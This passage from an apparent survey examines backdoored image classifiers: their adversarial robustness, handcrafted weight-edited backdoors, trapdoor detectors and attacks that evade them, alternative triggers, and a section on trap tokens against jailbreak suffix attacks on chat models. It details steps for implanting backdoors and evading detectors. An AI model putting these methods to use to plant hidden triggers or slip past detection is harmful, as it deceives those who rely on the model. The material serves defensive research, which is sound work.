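| 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 40% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 80% | 40% |
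| 0.5/255 | 100% | 80% |

The backdoored model is twice as easy to attack, but a test at 8/255 would show no difference. Researchers can avoid this by testing several small limits, or by using an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and comparing the medians (here 1.75 steps and about 0.9). *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) had to lower ε from the usual 8/255 to 2/255 because the larger limit hid small differences in robustness between clean architectures. The attack must also estimate the smallest perturbation well. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced one such attack, warns that cruder methods can lead to wrong conclusions about which network is more robust.

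A backdoor must make a model easier to attack if its trigger stays within the perturbation limit ε, because a triggered image is then also an adversarial example. If such a trigger works on 99% of images from outside the target class, robust accuracy on those images can't exceed 1% at ε, however robust the model would be without the backdoor. For triggers that exceed ε, such as a BadNets patch, only experiments can show whether the backdoor makes small perturbations more likely to succeed.

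### Weaknesses built into a working model

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, asked how to make a robust classifier fragile without changing its answers on natural images. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Take a direction u of length 1 in which natural images do not vary, so that ⟨u, x⟩ = 0 for all of them, and replace the weights with

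w′ = w + k·u

The scores of natural images stay the same, but the longer weight vector brings the class boundary closer to them, as in the linear model of the previous section. If w has length 1 and is perpendicular to u, setting k = 10 brings the boundary about ten times closer. Tanay and colleagues made this change to a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate stayed at 2.0% for every k they tried, up to 100, but as k grew, smaller perturbations along u were enough to fool it.

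They then edited the first layer of a four-layer network trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, so that it responded strongly to 32 directions in which the training images hardly vary. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0%. On 1,000 test images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the median Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to produce a confident wrong answer fell from 1.5 to 0.067. If a perturbation of that length is spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, each value changes by about 0.3 on a 0–255 scale, down from about 7 before the edit.

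Unlike most backdoor studies, this comparison uses the original model as a control and a measure without a floor effect. It shows that a hidden change can make a model more than twenty times easier to attack at the same clean accuracy. However, the researchers designed the edit for that purpose, and it has no single trigger, so an ordinary backdoor may not have this effect.

A second experiment comes closer to an ordinary backdoor. Tanay and colleagues took a picture of an apple and kept only the part along the directions that account for the last 0.5% of the variation among CIFAR-10 images. They added this faint pattern to some of the training images, labelled those images as a target class, and trained a Wide ResNet. They repeated the experiment with five apple pictures. With half of the training images poisoned, accuracy on clean images averaged 94.9%, against 95.2% for a clean model.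 The patterns barely affected the clean model but reliably fooled the poisoned ones, even when only 0.1% of the training images (about 50) carried the pattern. At 0.01%, or about five images, the attack was much less effective.

A handful of poisoned images can make a model vulnerable to an imperceptible pattern that wouldn't fool a clean model. But the experiments used only that planted pattern on the poisoned networks, so they don't show whether unrelated perturbations also became more effective.

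An implant can also weaken a model against one attack but not another. *Amplification trojan network* (2023) describes a small extra network that alters each image before it reaches the classifier and magnifies any adversarial perturbation. For one small classifier, accuracy was 36.63% under the one-step FGSM attack without the implant and 13.57% under the corresponding attack with it. Clean accuracy fell only from 91.02% to 90.07%. Under DeepFool, accuracy rose slightly with the implant, but DeepFool doesn't strictly limit the size of its perturbations, so the paper compares their average length instead.

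### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Poisoning changes the whole course of training, so any loss of robustness might come from the training and not from the backdoor. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, separated the two by implanting backdoors without any poisoned training. They started from a finished clean model and edited its weights in four steps, using between 50 and 250 images:

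1. They set each unit's output to zero in turn and kept as candidates the units that the model could lose without losing accuracy.
2. They ran clean and triggered images through the model and, in each layer, selected the 3–10% of units whose activations differed most between the two. They then raised the incoming weights until the two sets of activations overlapped by less than 1%.
3. They lowered each unit's bias, the constant added to its input, so that clean images mostly left the unit at zero. A unit at zero passes back no gradient, so later fine-tuning on clean data hardly changes the edited weights.
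4. They raised the weights from these units to the target class, so that the trigger greatly increased its score.

They could also replace a few filters in convolutional layers with copies of the trigger pattern. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they instead optimised the trigger to have a larger effect on a hidden layer. The resulting backdoors worked at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

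Hong and colleagues then attacked the poisoned and handcrafted models with ten steps of PGD. The table shows accuracy on the perturbed test images, with a range where accuracy varied between triggers.

| Network and dataset | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 82% | 88–90% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 13% | 37–39% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 17% | 37–38% |
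| ConvNet, SVHN | 7% | 11–14% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 15% | 61–62% |

The CIFAR-10 ConvNet with a checkerboard trigger had the largest gap, 15% against 62%. Clean accuracy can't explain the gap, since both versions classified 91% of unaltered images correctly. On average, over ten models of each kind, the poisoned CIFAR-10 models also tended to classify adversarial examples as the target class, but the handcrafted ones did not.

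The table doesn't show whether poisoning makes models easier to attack, because it has no results for clean models. Hong and colleagues trained 20 clean models per dataset as starting points but do not report how those models did under PGD, so the table compares only two ways of implanting a backdoor. A clean ConvNet might score about 60%, which would mean that poisoning made the model easier to attack. It might equally score about 15%, which would mean that poisoning had no effect and handcrafting made PGD less effective. Whatever the clean score is, it must differ from one of the two backdoored models' scores by at least 23 points, so at least one way of implanting a backdoor changed the result substantially.

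The handcrafted figure may overstate robustness, because PGD follows gradients and the editing creates units designed to pass back none for clean images. Greatly enlarged weights can also make a model so confident that its gradients almost vanish. In either case, PGD would more often miss small harmful perturbations. Tanay and colleagues guarded against the second problem by rescaling their models' outputs to a median confidence of 95% before attacking them. A useful check would have been to compute perturbations on the clean starting model and apply them to the handcrafted one. Hong and colleagues warn that the higher scores could give a buyer a false sense of security.

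They also do not state ε. The 15% score suggests that ε was below 8/255 or that the attack was weak. The gap is visible because the scores are not all near zero, but without ε, readers cannot compare them with the scores of clean models in other papers.

Their explanation is that poisoning, unlike handcrafting, produces a large minimum in the loss, which gradient methods find easily. As evidence, they report the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. On triggered images, it was usually smaller for handcrafted models than for poisoned ones: 10.58 against 33.03 for SVHN with a checkerboard, and 0.01 against 0.77 for MNIST with a square. For SVHN with a square, it was slightly larger (17.91 against 15.31).

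This only weakly supports the explanation. The measurements vary widely (the 10.58 has a standard deviation of 27.83), and the two kinds of model had nearly the same values on clean SVHN images. PGD starts from clean images and changes their pixels, whereas the Hessian describes changes to weights. Hong and colleagues computed the Hessian only for fully connected networks, not for the ConvNet with the largest gap.

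### Perturbations that had also been the trigger

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* tests targeted PGD perturbations on two versions of a pre-activation ResNet-18 classifier, one clean and one trained on data with 1% poison. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) computed the perturbations on a separate network, the generator, and applied them to the classifiers at 8/255.

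| Generator | Success on clean classifier | Success on backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 75.52% | 96.52% |
| ResNet-18 | 61.36% | 96.82% |

The backdoor raised the attack success rate by 34 percentage points on average. Perturbations lose some of their effect when transferred between networks, so success rates on clean models are far enough below 100% for the increase to be visible.

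However, these perturbations were also the triggers. To poison the data, Huang and colleagues had used the same method to push images towards a class and then labelled them as that class, so the backdoored classifier had been trained to respond to the kind of perturbation they tested it with. Their comparison does show what they intended, that the attack relied on a backdoor and not just on perturbations transferring between networks. Evidence of a general weakness would have to come from perturbations unlike the trigger, such as PGD perturbations applied to a model with a BadNets patch backdoor. Huang and colleagues trained such a model, but they report only the patch's success rate (99.87%, against 0.52% on a clean classifier).

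### Optimising the input and the model together

An attacker who controls both the model and the input can divide the work between them. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied this for a single chosen image x₀ that the attacker wants in class t. They looked for a perturbed image x and model weights θ that minimise

L(θ, x, t) + λ·‖x − x₀‖ + ν·S(θ)

where S(θ) is the share of other images whose predicted class changes, and λ and ν set the price of each kind of side effect. The method alternates between PGD steps on the image and retraining the model on its usual data mixed with copies of the perturbed image. With the original weights, this is an ordinary adversarial attack. With the original image, it is pure poisoning.

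Pang and colleagues found that when an attacker both perturbs the input and poisons the model, a little of one greatly reduces how much of the other is needed. They call this the leverage effect. On GTSRB traffic signs, where they required 90% confidence in the wrong class, a perturbation 5% as large as a purely adversarial attack needs removed more than 48% of the side effects of pure poisoning. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of those side effects reduced the necessary perturbation by 37%. The reduction in side effects is small in absolute terms, because pure poisoning lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points on GTSRB and 0.12 on CIFAR-10.

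They also report an amplification effect, in which the two methods together achieve more than either could alone. On skin-lesion images, a perturbation of relative size 0.2 gave a confidence of about 0.25 in the wrong class, and poisoning with a relative side effect of 0.2 gave about 0.4. Optimising both together within the same limits gave more than 0.8.

Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. Changing an image's class without altering the image requires bending the model's class boundary outwards until it encloses the image, and any other image inside the bulge changes class too. They treat the bulge as a cap cut from a sphere in d dimensions and prove that, in this simplified two-class setting, perturbing the image to move it some fraction of the way to the boundary always reduces these side effects by a larger fraction. The volume of a shallow cap grows roughly as its height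 to the power (d + 1)/2. With d = 50, moving the image 5% of the way reduces the volume to 0.95²⁵·⁵, or about 27%, of its original size.

The same approach improves ordinary backdoors. When Pang and colleagues optimised a TrojanNN trigger together with the model, it succeeded 39 points more often on GTSRB than the standard version at the same size and transparency. Poisoning can therefore make a chosen image or trigger much easier to use in an attack. But the term S(θ) penalises changes in the model's behaviour on all other images, so the method is designed to avoid weakening the model in general.

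### Comparisons with clean models

Few studies compare the robust accuracy of a backdoored model with that of an otherwise identical clean model when neither is near zero, and work from 2025 and 2026 has not changed that. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports robust accuracy for models with its Grond backdoor before and after adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), which shows the effect of the training rather than the backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* varies the share of poisoned training data in adversarially trained models, whose robust accuracy is well above zero. Their error rate on perturbed test images was 9% at both the lowest share and 5% poison, and 19% at the highest share. But the backdoor worked at most 5% of the time in those models, so the increase probably comes more from the wrong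 labels in the poisoned data than from a working backdoor.

Abad and colleagues do not report attacking their clean models. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD succeeded so often with most triggers that comparing the results shows little, but their Tiny-ImageNet results are more informative. At 8/255, PGD reached the target class on 34.49% of images for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and 91.50% for one with a Blend backdoor, although the architecture, training recipe and target class were the same. The rate for a clean model trained the same way would have to differ from at least one of these by at least 28 points. Unless training runs vary enormously by chance, at least one of the backdoors therefore made the target class much easier or much harder to reach. The results don't show which one did, and they don't cover untargeted attacks.

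Images that carry the trigger may be harder to attack than clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work in which PGD needed substantially more steps to change the predicted label of a triggered image. A backdoored model can therefore be more stable than its clean counterpart on some inputs, even if it is more fragile on others.

The clearest reported difference between backdoored and clean models is how often an adversarial perturbation transfers from one image to others. *TOP* (2021) found that a perturbation computed for one image fooled the model on other images more often in poisoned models than in clean ones, across a variety of architectures and triggers. The difference was consistent enough to detect poisoned models in TrojAI, a benchmark of clean and backdoored networks. This is a weakness because an attacker could reuse one perturbation instead of computing a new one each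 time. But it doesn't mean that a smaller perturbation is enough to attack any single image, so a model could become easier to attack with one shared perturbation while its robust accuracy under ordinary PGD stayed the same.

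## Backdoors planted on purpose to catch adversarial attacks

If adversarial attacks on a backdoored model tend to use the backdoor, a model's owner can plant one as a trap. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, call such a backdoor a trapdoor. The owner knows how the trapdoor changes the model's internal activations, and can therefore recognise adversarial examples that rely on it. Studies conflict on whether ordinary backdoors attract untargeted attacks, but the owner of a trapdoor can choose its pattern, the amount of poisoned data and the protected classes so that attacks are as likely as possible to use it. The defence assumes that the attacker has the model's weights but not its training data or the detector.

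### Planting the trapdoor and recognising attacks

The owner first chooses a pattern for each class to be protected. To protect a single class, Shan and colleagues used a square of random noise, 6 by 6 pixels, in the bottom right corner. To protect every class, they gave each one its own set of five smaller squares at random positions. They mixed the noise δ faintly into the image:

x′ = (1 − κ)x + κδ

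With κ at 0.1, a pixel value of 200 mixed with a noise value of 50 becomes 185. No value changes by more than about 25 steps on the 255-step scale, so an attack limited to 8 steps could reproduce about a third of the largest change. For an opaque BadNets patch, the figure was about 3%.

The owner then trains the model to minimise

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ L(θ, x + Δₜ, t)

where Δₜ is the trapdoor for class t, the sum runs over the protected classes other than the correct one, and λ sets the weight of the trapdoors. This is ordinary backdoor training with several target classes. Nothing in it refers to gradients or adversarial attacks.

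After training, the owner records a signature for each trapdoor:

Sₜ = average of g(x + Δₜ) over images x from other classes

Here g(x) is the list of activations just before the model's final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities. For each new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the signature for the class that the model predicts. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image as adversarial. The owner sets the threshold using clean images, for example so that only 5% of them are flagged.

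### Detection rates and costs

Shan and colleagues tested six targeted attacks: FGSM, PGD, C&W, Elastic Net (a variant of C&W), and BPDA and SPSA, which are designed for models with missing or misleading gradients. The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every class and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Dataset | Classes | Detection rate across the six attacks | Clean accuracy, original model | Clean accuracy, with trapdoors |
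|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Trapdoors lowered the models' accuracy by at most about one percentage point, even when the face recogniser had 1,283 of them. False alarms are the larger drawback, since the detector rejects 5% of clean images. When the researchers lowered that rate to 2%, the lowest detection rate fell to 88.3%.

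These results are better evidence that attacks use the backdoor than the feature distances reported by Mu and Niu, which a shared predicted label could explain. In the all-class version of the trapdoor defence, the detector compares a genuine airplane with the signature of the airplane trapdoor. The low false-positive rate means that genuine airplanes seldom match this signature, so the adversarial "airplanes" resembled trapdoored images in a way that real airplanes seldom did. Detection of C&W attacks on GTSRB also stayed above 96% when the researchers took the signature from any layer after the first two, including layers well before the model's final classification.

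Shan and colleagues also report that at most 3% of adversarial examples computed on the original clean model reached the intended class on the trapdoored one. They conclude that the trapdoor had changed the model substantially. But targeted examples often transfer poorly even without a trapdoor. In *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020), C&W examples from a substitute model fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier only 3.0% of the time, although the substitute had been trained on different data.

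### Why an attack might follow the trapdoor

A targeted attack searches for a small change that lowers the loss on the chosen class t. Training has already made that loss low for nearly every image with the trigger Δₜ added. Shan and colleagues describe this as a large new dip in the loss near each image, which an optimiser reaches more easily than the model's natural weaknesses.

They support this picture with two theorems. Both apply when the trapdoor works on at least a fraction 1 − μ of images and an adversarial example has nearly the same features as the trapdoored image. Under the first theorem, the adversarial example also succeeds with probability at least 1 − μ. The second covers the case where the attacker's images come from a different distribution, at a statistical distance of at most ρ from the owner's, and the guarantee drops to 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if the trapdoor works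 97% of the time and the distance is 0.05, the attack would succeed at least 92% of the time.

Both theorems assume that the adversarial example resembles the trapdoored image. They show that an attack would succeed if it followed the trapdoor, but not that it would follow it, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. The proof treats the direction from x to x + Δₜ as the main gradient direction, but training only sets the model's target outputs at those two points and doesn't fix the gradient at x, where the attack starts.

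Zhang and colleagues built a counterexample from three networks: an ordinary classifier C, a decoder W that reads which trapdoor an image carries, and a detector D that outputs the probability that it carries one. The combined model is

M(x) = D(x)·W(x) + (1 − D(x))·C(x)

On a clean image, D is close to 0 and the model behaves like C. On a trapdoored image, D is close to 1 and W supplies the class the owner assigned to that trapdoor. The model therefore meets both training goals. But on 10,000 MNIST test images, the gradient came mainly from C. An attack would therefore proceed much as it would without the trapdoor, and the signature would not reveal the attack.

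Ordinary training may rarely produce such a neat separation. Still, Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors, which were also built to stay inactive on clean images, did not draw adversarial examples towards the target class either. Zhang and colleagues instead propose shaping the gradients directly. They add a watermark decoder's output to the classifier's, so any step that raises a class's score also tends to strengthen that class's watermark, which a detector can read.

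### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

The detection rates above are for attackers who didn't know about the defence. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) took the defence into account, searching for images that the model would misclassify and whose activations did not resemble the signature. With the same perturbation limit of 8/255, the baseline detector caught none of these images at a false-positive rate of 10%. Its AUC, the probability that it gives an adversarial image a higher score than a clean one, fell to 0.02, where guessing would give 0.5.

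If ordinary attacks reliably follow the trapdoor, an attacker who doesn't know its signature can estimate it well by averaging the activations of the resulting adversarial examples. A trapdoor that attracts attacks more strongly is therefore easier to locate and avoid.

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini on these attacks before publication and report that the attacks break the basic defence. To mitigate them, they compared only a random subset of activations, which the owner can change at any time, and planted several trapdoors per class. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded undetected nearly 90% of the time against the basic version, and about 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the activations. Extra trapdoors helped only slightly against this attacker. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with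 Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) reports a later attack on a CIFAR-10 version with random subsets, which succeeded essentially every time at a 5% false-positive rate. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

Adversarial perturbations within the limit therefore did not have to resemble the trapdoor, even though the ones that standard attacks found did. The trapdoor had added an easy way to reach the protected class without removing the others. Some of the evasive images may still have partly used the trapdoor, since they only had to keep their activations below a similarity threshold. But a detector that relies on the trapdoor attracting attacks fails once the attacker has a reason to avoid the trapdoor.

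### Later versions

Researchers have since used the idea against other attacks. *Trap-MID* (2024) describes trapdoors that mislead model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data from a model. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) protect text classifiers against universal triggers, short phrases that change the prediction for almost any text. They search for trapdoor words for each class, then train a second network to recognise the trapdoors' effect. Against attackers unaware of the trapdoors, their method detected up to 99% of attacks, with false-positive rates below 2% in most cases.

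*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chat models. It targets attacks that append an optimised string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request so that the model complies. The owner fine-tunes the model so that certain rare "trap tokens" look promising to an attacker searching for a suffix. Across three models and five attacks, 124 of 1,500 attempts still succeeded. The trap tokens identified 109 of these, but 91 of the 109 came from a single attack. For the widely used GCG attack, they identified four of the nine successful attempts.

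In a closer test with GCG on one model, 20% of the optimised suffixes contained a trap token, compared with none on the undefended model. When Du and colleagues left out the training term that makes the gradient favour trap tokens, the share fell to 5%, so the attraction depended heavily on that term. The traps were also easy to avoid, since only 1% of suffixes were still recognisable when the attacker excluded all the trap tokens. None of those attacks succeeded, though, so the fine-tuning must have protected the model in some way other than making attacks traceable.

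Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, reverse the procedure. They first measure what adversarial perturbations do to a model's activations, then make that change the trigger. Their model is CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. From 1,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, they compute the average shift in one layer's activations and keep the part, t, that lies in directions clean images hardly use. They then edit that layer's weights W directly:

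W′ = W + y·tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Activation along t now produces an extra output in a known direction y, which a detector can read. The method adjusts the flagged images slightly before classifying them. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 1/255 rose from 1.0% to 52.3%. This defence requires only that attacks shift the activations in a fairly consistent direction, not that they follow an implanted pattern. An attacker who knew that direction could try to avoid it, much as Carlini avoided the trapdoor signature.

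### What trapdoors imply for ordinary backdoors

Shan and colleagues used plain poisoning to make image trapdoors that attract adversarial attacks, without adding a loss term to shape the gradients. An attacker who poisons a model in the same way could plausibly create the same attraction by accident.

But the owner's design choices make a trapdoor more likely to attract adversarial attacks, and an attacker planting a backdoor may not make the same choices. The trapdoors are faint enough that a small perturbation can partly imitate them, and the owner can plant one for every class that an attack might target. Each trapdoor worked on at least 97% of test images. Shan and colleagues also used plenty of poisoned data, although the paper gives the ratio of trapdoored to clean images as 0.1 in one place and 0.5 in another for most datasets. When that ratio fell below about 0.03 on GTSRB, the model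 failed to learn the trapdoor, and detection failed too. However, reliability alone does not make a backdoor attract attacks, as the equally reliable BadNets backdoor of Abad and colleagues showed.

The type of attack matters more. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the trapdoor defence as working only against targeted attacks. In their single-class experiments, Shan and colleagues aimed every attack at the protected class. The results show that an attack aimed at a class tends to reach it through that class's backdoor, but they can't show whether a trapdoor draws in attacks that would otherwise have ended in another class. The theorem of Mu and colleagues has the same restriction. To test whether trapdoors redirect attacks, researchers would need to plant a trapdoor for one class, run untargeted attacks, and compare the share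 that ends in that class with the share in an otherwise identical model without the trapdoor.

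## Other triggers that activate the same backdoor

A model learns its trigger from poisoned examples, which don't specify how closely an input must match it. Patterns that the attacker never chose can therefore activate the backdoor too. Those unlike the original trigger are called alternative triggers. Patterns that lead to the target class are easy to find, but it is harder to show that they activate the backdoor, because an ordinary adversarial example can reach the same class without using the backdoor.

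### Triggers built from adversarial examples

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, took the position of an outsider who has a poisoned classifier and some test images, but neither the trigger nor the training data. Adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks look like noise to people. Perturbations of robust networks tend to show recognisable features of the wrong class, so the researchers first made the classifier more robust without retraining it. Their method, denoised smoothing, adds random noise n to an image, removes it with a separate denoising network D, and passes the result to the classifier f. The smoothed classifier gives the most likely answer over many noise samples:

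g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(D(x + n)) = c ), with n drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Sun and colleagues then ran an untargeted attack on the smoothed classifier, allowing large perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 20 or 60. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, overwriting a patch of 30 by 30 pixels changes an image by at most √2,700, or about 52, so the larger limit is enough for the attack to add a whole trigger. For the poisoned models, many of the resulting images contained dense spots in the trigger's colours. A person picked out a spot and either cropped it or filled a square with one of its colours, then pasted the resulting patch onto other test images.

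The researchers tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, using three poisoning methods with two or five classes each. In all six, the constructed patches worked better than the attacker's trigger. On a five-class BadNets model, the best of several constructed patches succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger. Patches cropped at random from the same adversarial images succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time. A black-and-white trigger on a panda classifier left no obvious coloured spots, but crops from more heavily perturbed images still succeeded up to 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the attacker's trigger.

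These patches might have been ordinary adversarial patches, like the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, which needs no backdoor. To check, Sun and colleagues applied the same procedure to clean classifiers. In a user study with models from the TrojAI benchmark, patches that participants built this way succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones, so the procedure evidently depends on the backdoor. The evidence is less clear for two other clean TrojAI models, because Sun and colleagues report only that these models classified more than half of the patched images correctly. The method is also limited to patch triggers, since a person can't crop a warp or a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

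### Several clusters of effective triggers

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) uses an optimiser instead of a person to search for a small patch that makes the model's predictions for all images as similar as possible. The optimiser doesn't need to know the target class. The researchers ran it 50 times, from different random starting points, on each of ten traffic-sign models with backdoors. Each model's trigger was a random patch of 2 by 2 pixels.

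The searches found many different patches, all equally effective, but only some resembled the original trigger. The patches usually formed four to six clusters per model, so they were not all slight variations of the original. Even the closest patch differed from it by an average of 0.17 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same search failed on 50 clean models. Harikumar and colleagues measured the entropy of the predicted classes, which is zero if every patched image gets the same label and 5.43 bits if 43 classes are equally common. The entropy was between 4.85 and 5.04 bits for clean traffic-sign models and at most 0.011 for poisoned ones. This control is stronger than hand-cropping because the optimiser searched directly for a patch that would work on every image. However, it covers only small patches and a small network, and larger adversarial patches can fool clean models.

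Harikumar and colleagues suggest that poisoned training forces the network to group two very different sets of images, real members of the target class and images with the trigger. In connecting the two, the network may also assign other patterns to that class. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, emphasise how simple most triggers are. A network easily learns a strong, simple feature and still recognises it when it is distorted, which makes the attack reliable but lets approximate copies activate the backdoor. They measure how selective a backdoor is with a score called exclusivity:

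exclusivity = 1 − ( ‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖ )^(R√N)

Here δ_max is the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor, δ_b is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows, R is that range, and N is the number of pixels in the trigger.

An ordinary BadNets backdoor scored close to 0% on exclusivity. Qiu and colleagues then added correctly labeled training images that carried the trigger with a random fifth of it blanked out. Exclusivity rose to 84–87%, the original trigger still worked, and the backdoor evaded most of the detection methods they tried. The exponent makes the rise in exclusivity look larger than it is. For a patch of 6 by 6 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the exponent is 6, so a score of 85% means that δ_max is still about 73% of the largest possible change. Some very different patterns therefore probably still activated the backdoor. Hong and colleagues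 also report that poisoning creates several valid triggers. They could hide handcrafted backdoors from a trigger-reconstruction method if they enlarged the trigger or accepted a lower success rate.

### An attack guided by the backdoor's features

Abad and colleagues look for alternative triggers through the model's internal features. Let φ(x) be the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They average these features over correctly classified clean images, then over the same images with the original trigger, and define the backdoor direction as the normalised difference:

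d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Their feature-guided attack changes an image x to maximise

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

CE is the cross-entropy loss, so the first term pushes the image toward the target class t, as in targeted PGD. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the image's features further along the backdoor direction. The attack takes up to 200 steps and keeps every pixel change within ε.

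In a BadNets model, moving the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the trigger's usual displacement, and to nearly 100% at the full displacement. Moving features along d is therefore enough to produce the attacker's label.

The table compares the guided attack with ordinary targeted PGD on ResNet-18 models, both at ε = 32/255, four times the usual limit.

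| Dataset and attack | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, guided | 99.8% | 99.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted PGD | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, guided | 96.3% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100, targeted PGD | 98.4% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 82.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, guided | 89.5% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 63.4% |
| Targeted PGD, Tiny-ImageNet | 93.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 68.8% |

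Targeted PGD, which doesn't use the backdoor direction, did at least as well in all twelve cases. Abad and colleagues infer from this that poisoned training makes alternative triggers common. But both attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, unlike Sun and colleagues' patches, which work on many images. The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 also cast doubt on this inference, because the original warp activated the backdoor on only 60% of images, yet both attacks reached the target class on all of them. The attacks may have pushed harder along the backdoor direction than the warp does, or reached the class in another way.

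### What the same attacks do to clean models

Running both attacks on a matching clean model would help to separate these explanations, but Abad and colleagues report testing their clean models only with the original triggers. A clean model that ignores those triggers may still be fooled by a perturbation optimised against the model.

Huang and colleagues call targeted PGD perturbations "positive triggers" because they push even a cleanly trained model towards the target label, whereas most backdoor triggers are neutral until poisoning links them to that label. With direct access to the gradients, targeted PGD at 32/255 would very likely succeed on nearly every image for a clean CIFAR-10 model. The high success rates on undefended CIFAR-10 models are therefore weak evidence of alternative triggers.

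Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran the closest available control in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They studied models that a defender had repaired so that the original trigger mostly stopped working. They added that trigger to the images, then optimised one further perturbation, shared by all images and limited to about 13/255, to restore the attacker's label. They also ran this attack on clean models.

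| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired backdoored models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |

The repaired models were easier to attack than the clean ones in every setting, so part of the backdoor may have survived. But the attack also succeeded on an average of 61.7% of images for clean models, which have no backdoor, compared with 79.3% for repaired models. Without the clean models for comparison, this ordinary adversarial success would have looked like a reactivated backdoor. The comparison is imperfect because the clean models did not go through the same repairs, which can themselves change how easily perturbations succeed.

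### What alignment with the backdoor direction proves

Abad and colleagues argue that the guided attack must use the backdoor because it moves features along d. They found that this alignment was higher for the guided attack than for targeted PGD, with the largest gap at β = 10. But the guided attack's objective rewards this alignment, so the result confirms that the optimisation worked and isn't independent evidence about the backdoor.

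An attack can also align with d in the features that feed the final layer without using anything the poisoning created. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features, and Abad and colleagues find that moving along d raises mainly the target's score, so the target's weights w_t must point partly along d. If the cosine between w_t and d is 0.6, an attack that pushes the features along w_t, the most direct way to raise the target's score, will also have a cosine of 0.6 with d. Karayalçin and colleagues attributed the alignment in late layers of their BadNets transformer mostly to this cause, so their results from middle layers are better evidence.

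The theoretical argument of Abad and colleagues has a similar limitation. They reason that a network compresses many different images into similar features, so many pixel changes can produce the same shift along d. This is plausible, but it applies to any direction in feature space, including one that leads from frogs to airplanes in a clean model. Researchers could test whether the perturbations use the backdoor by removing it from the features and checking whether the attack fails, or by checking whether the same perturbations fail on a clean twin.

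### Models after repair

Defenders usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works. Abad and colleagues tested two repairs on backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate the internal attention maps of a clean model. The table gives the success rates of the original trigger and new guided perturbations.

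| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Guided attack after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
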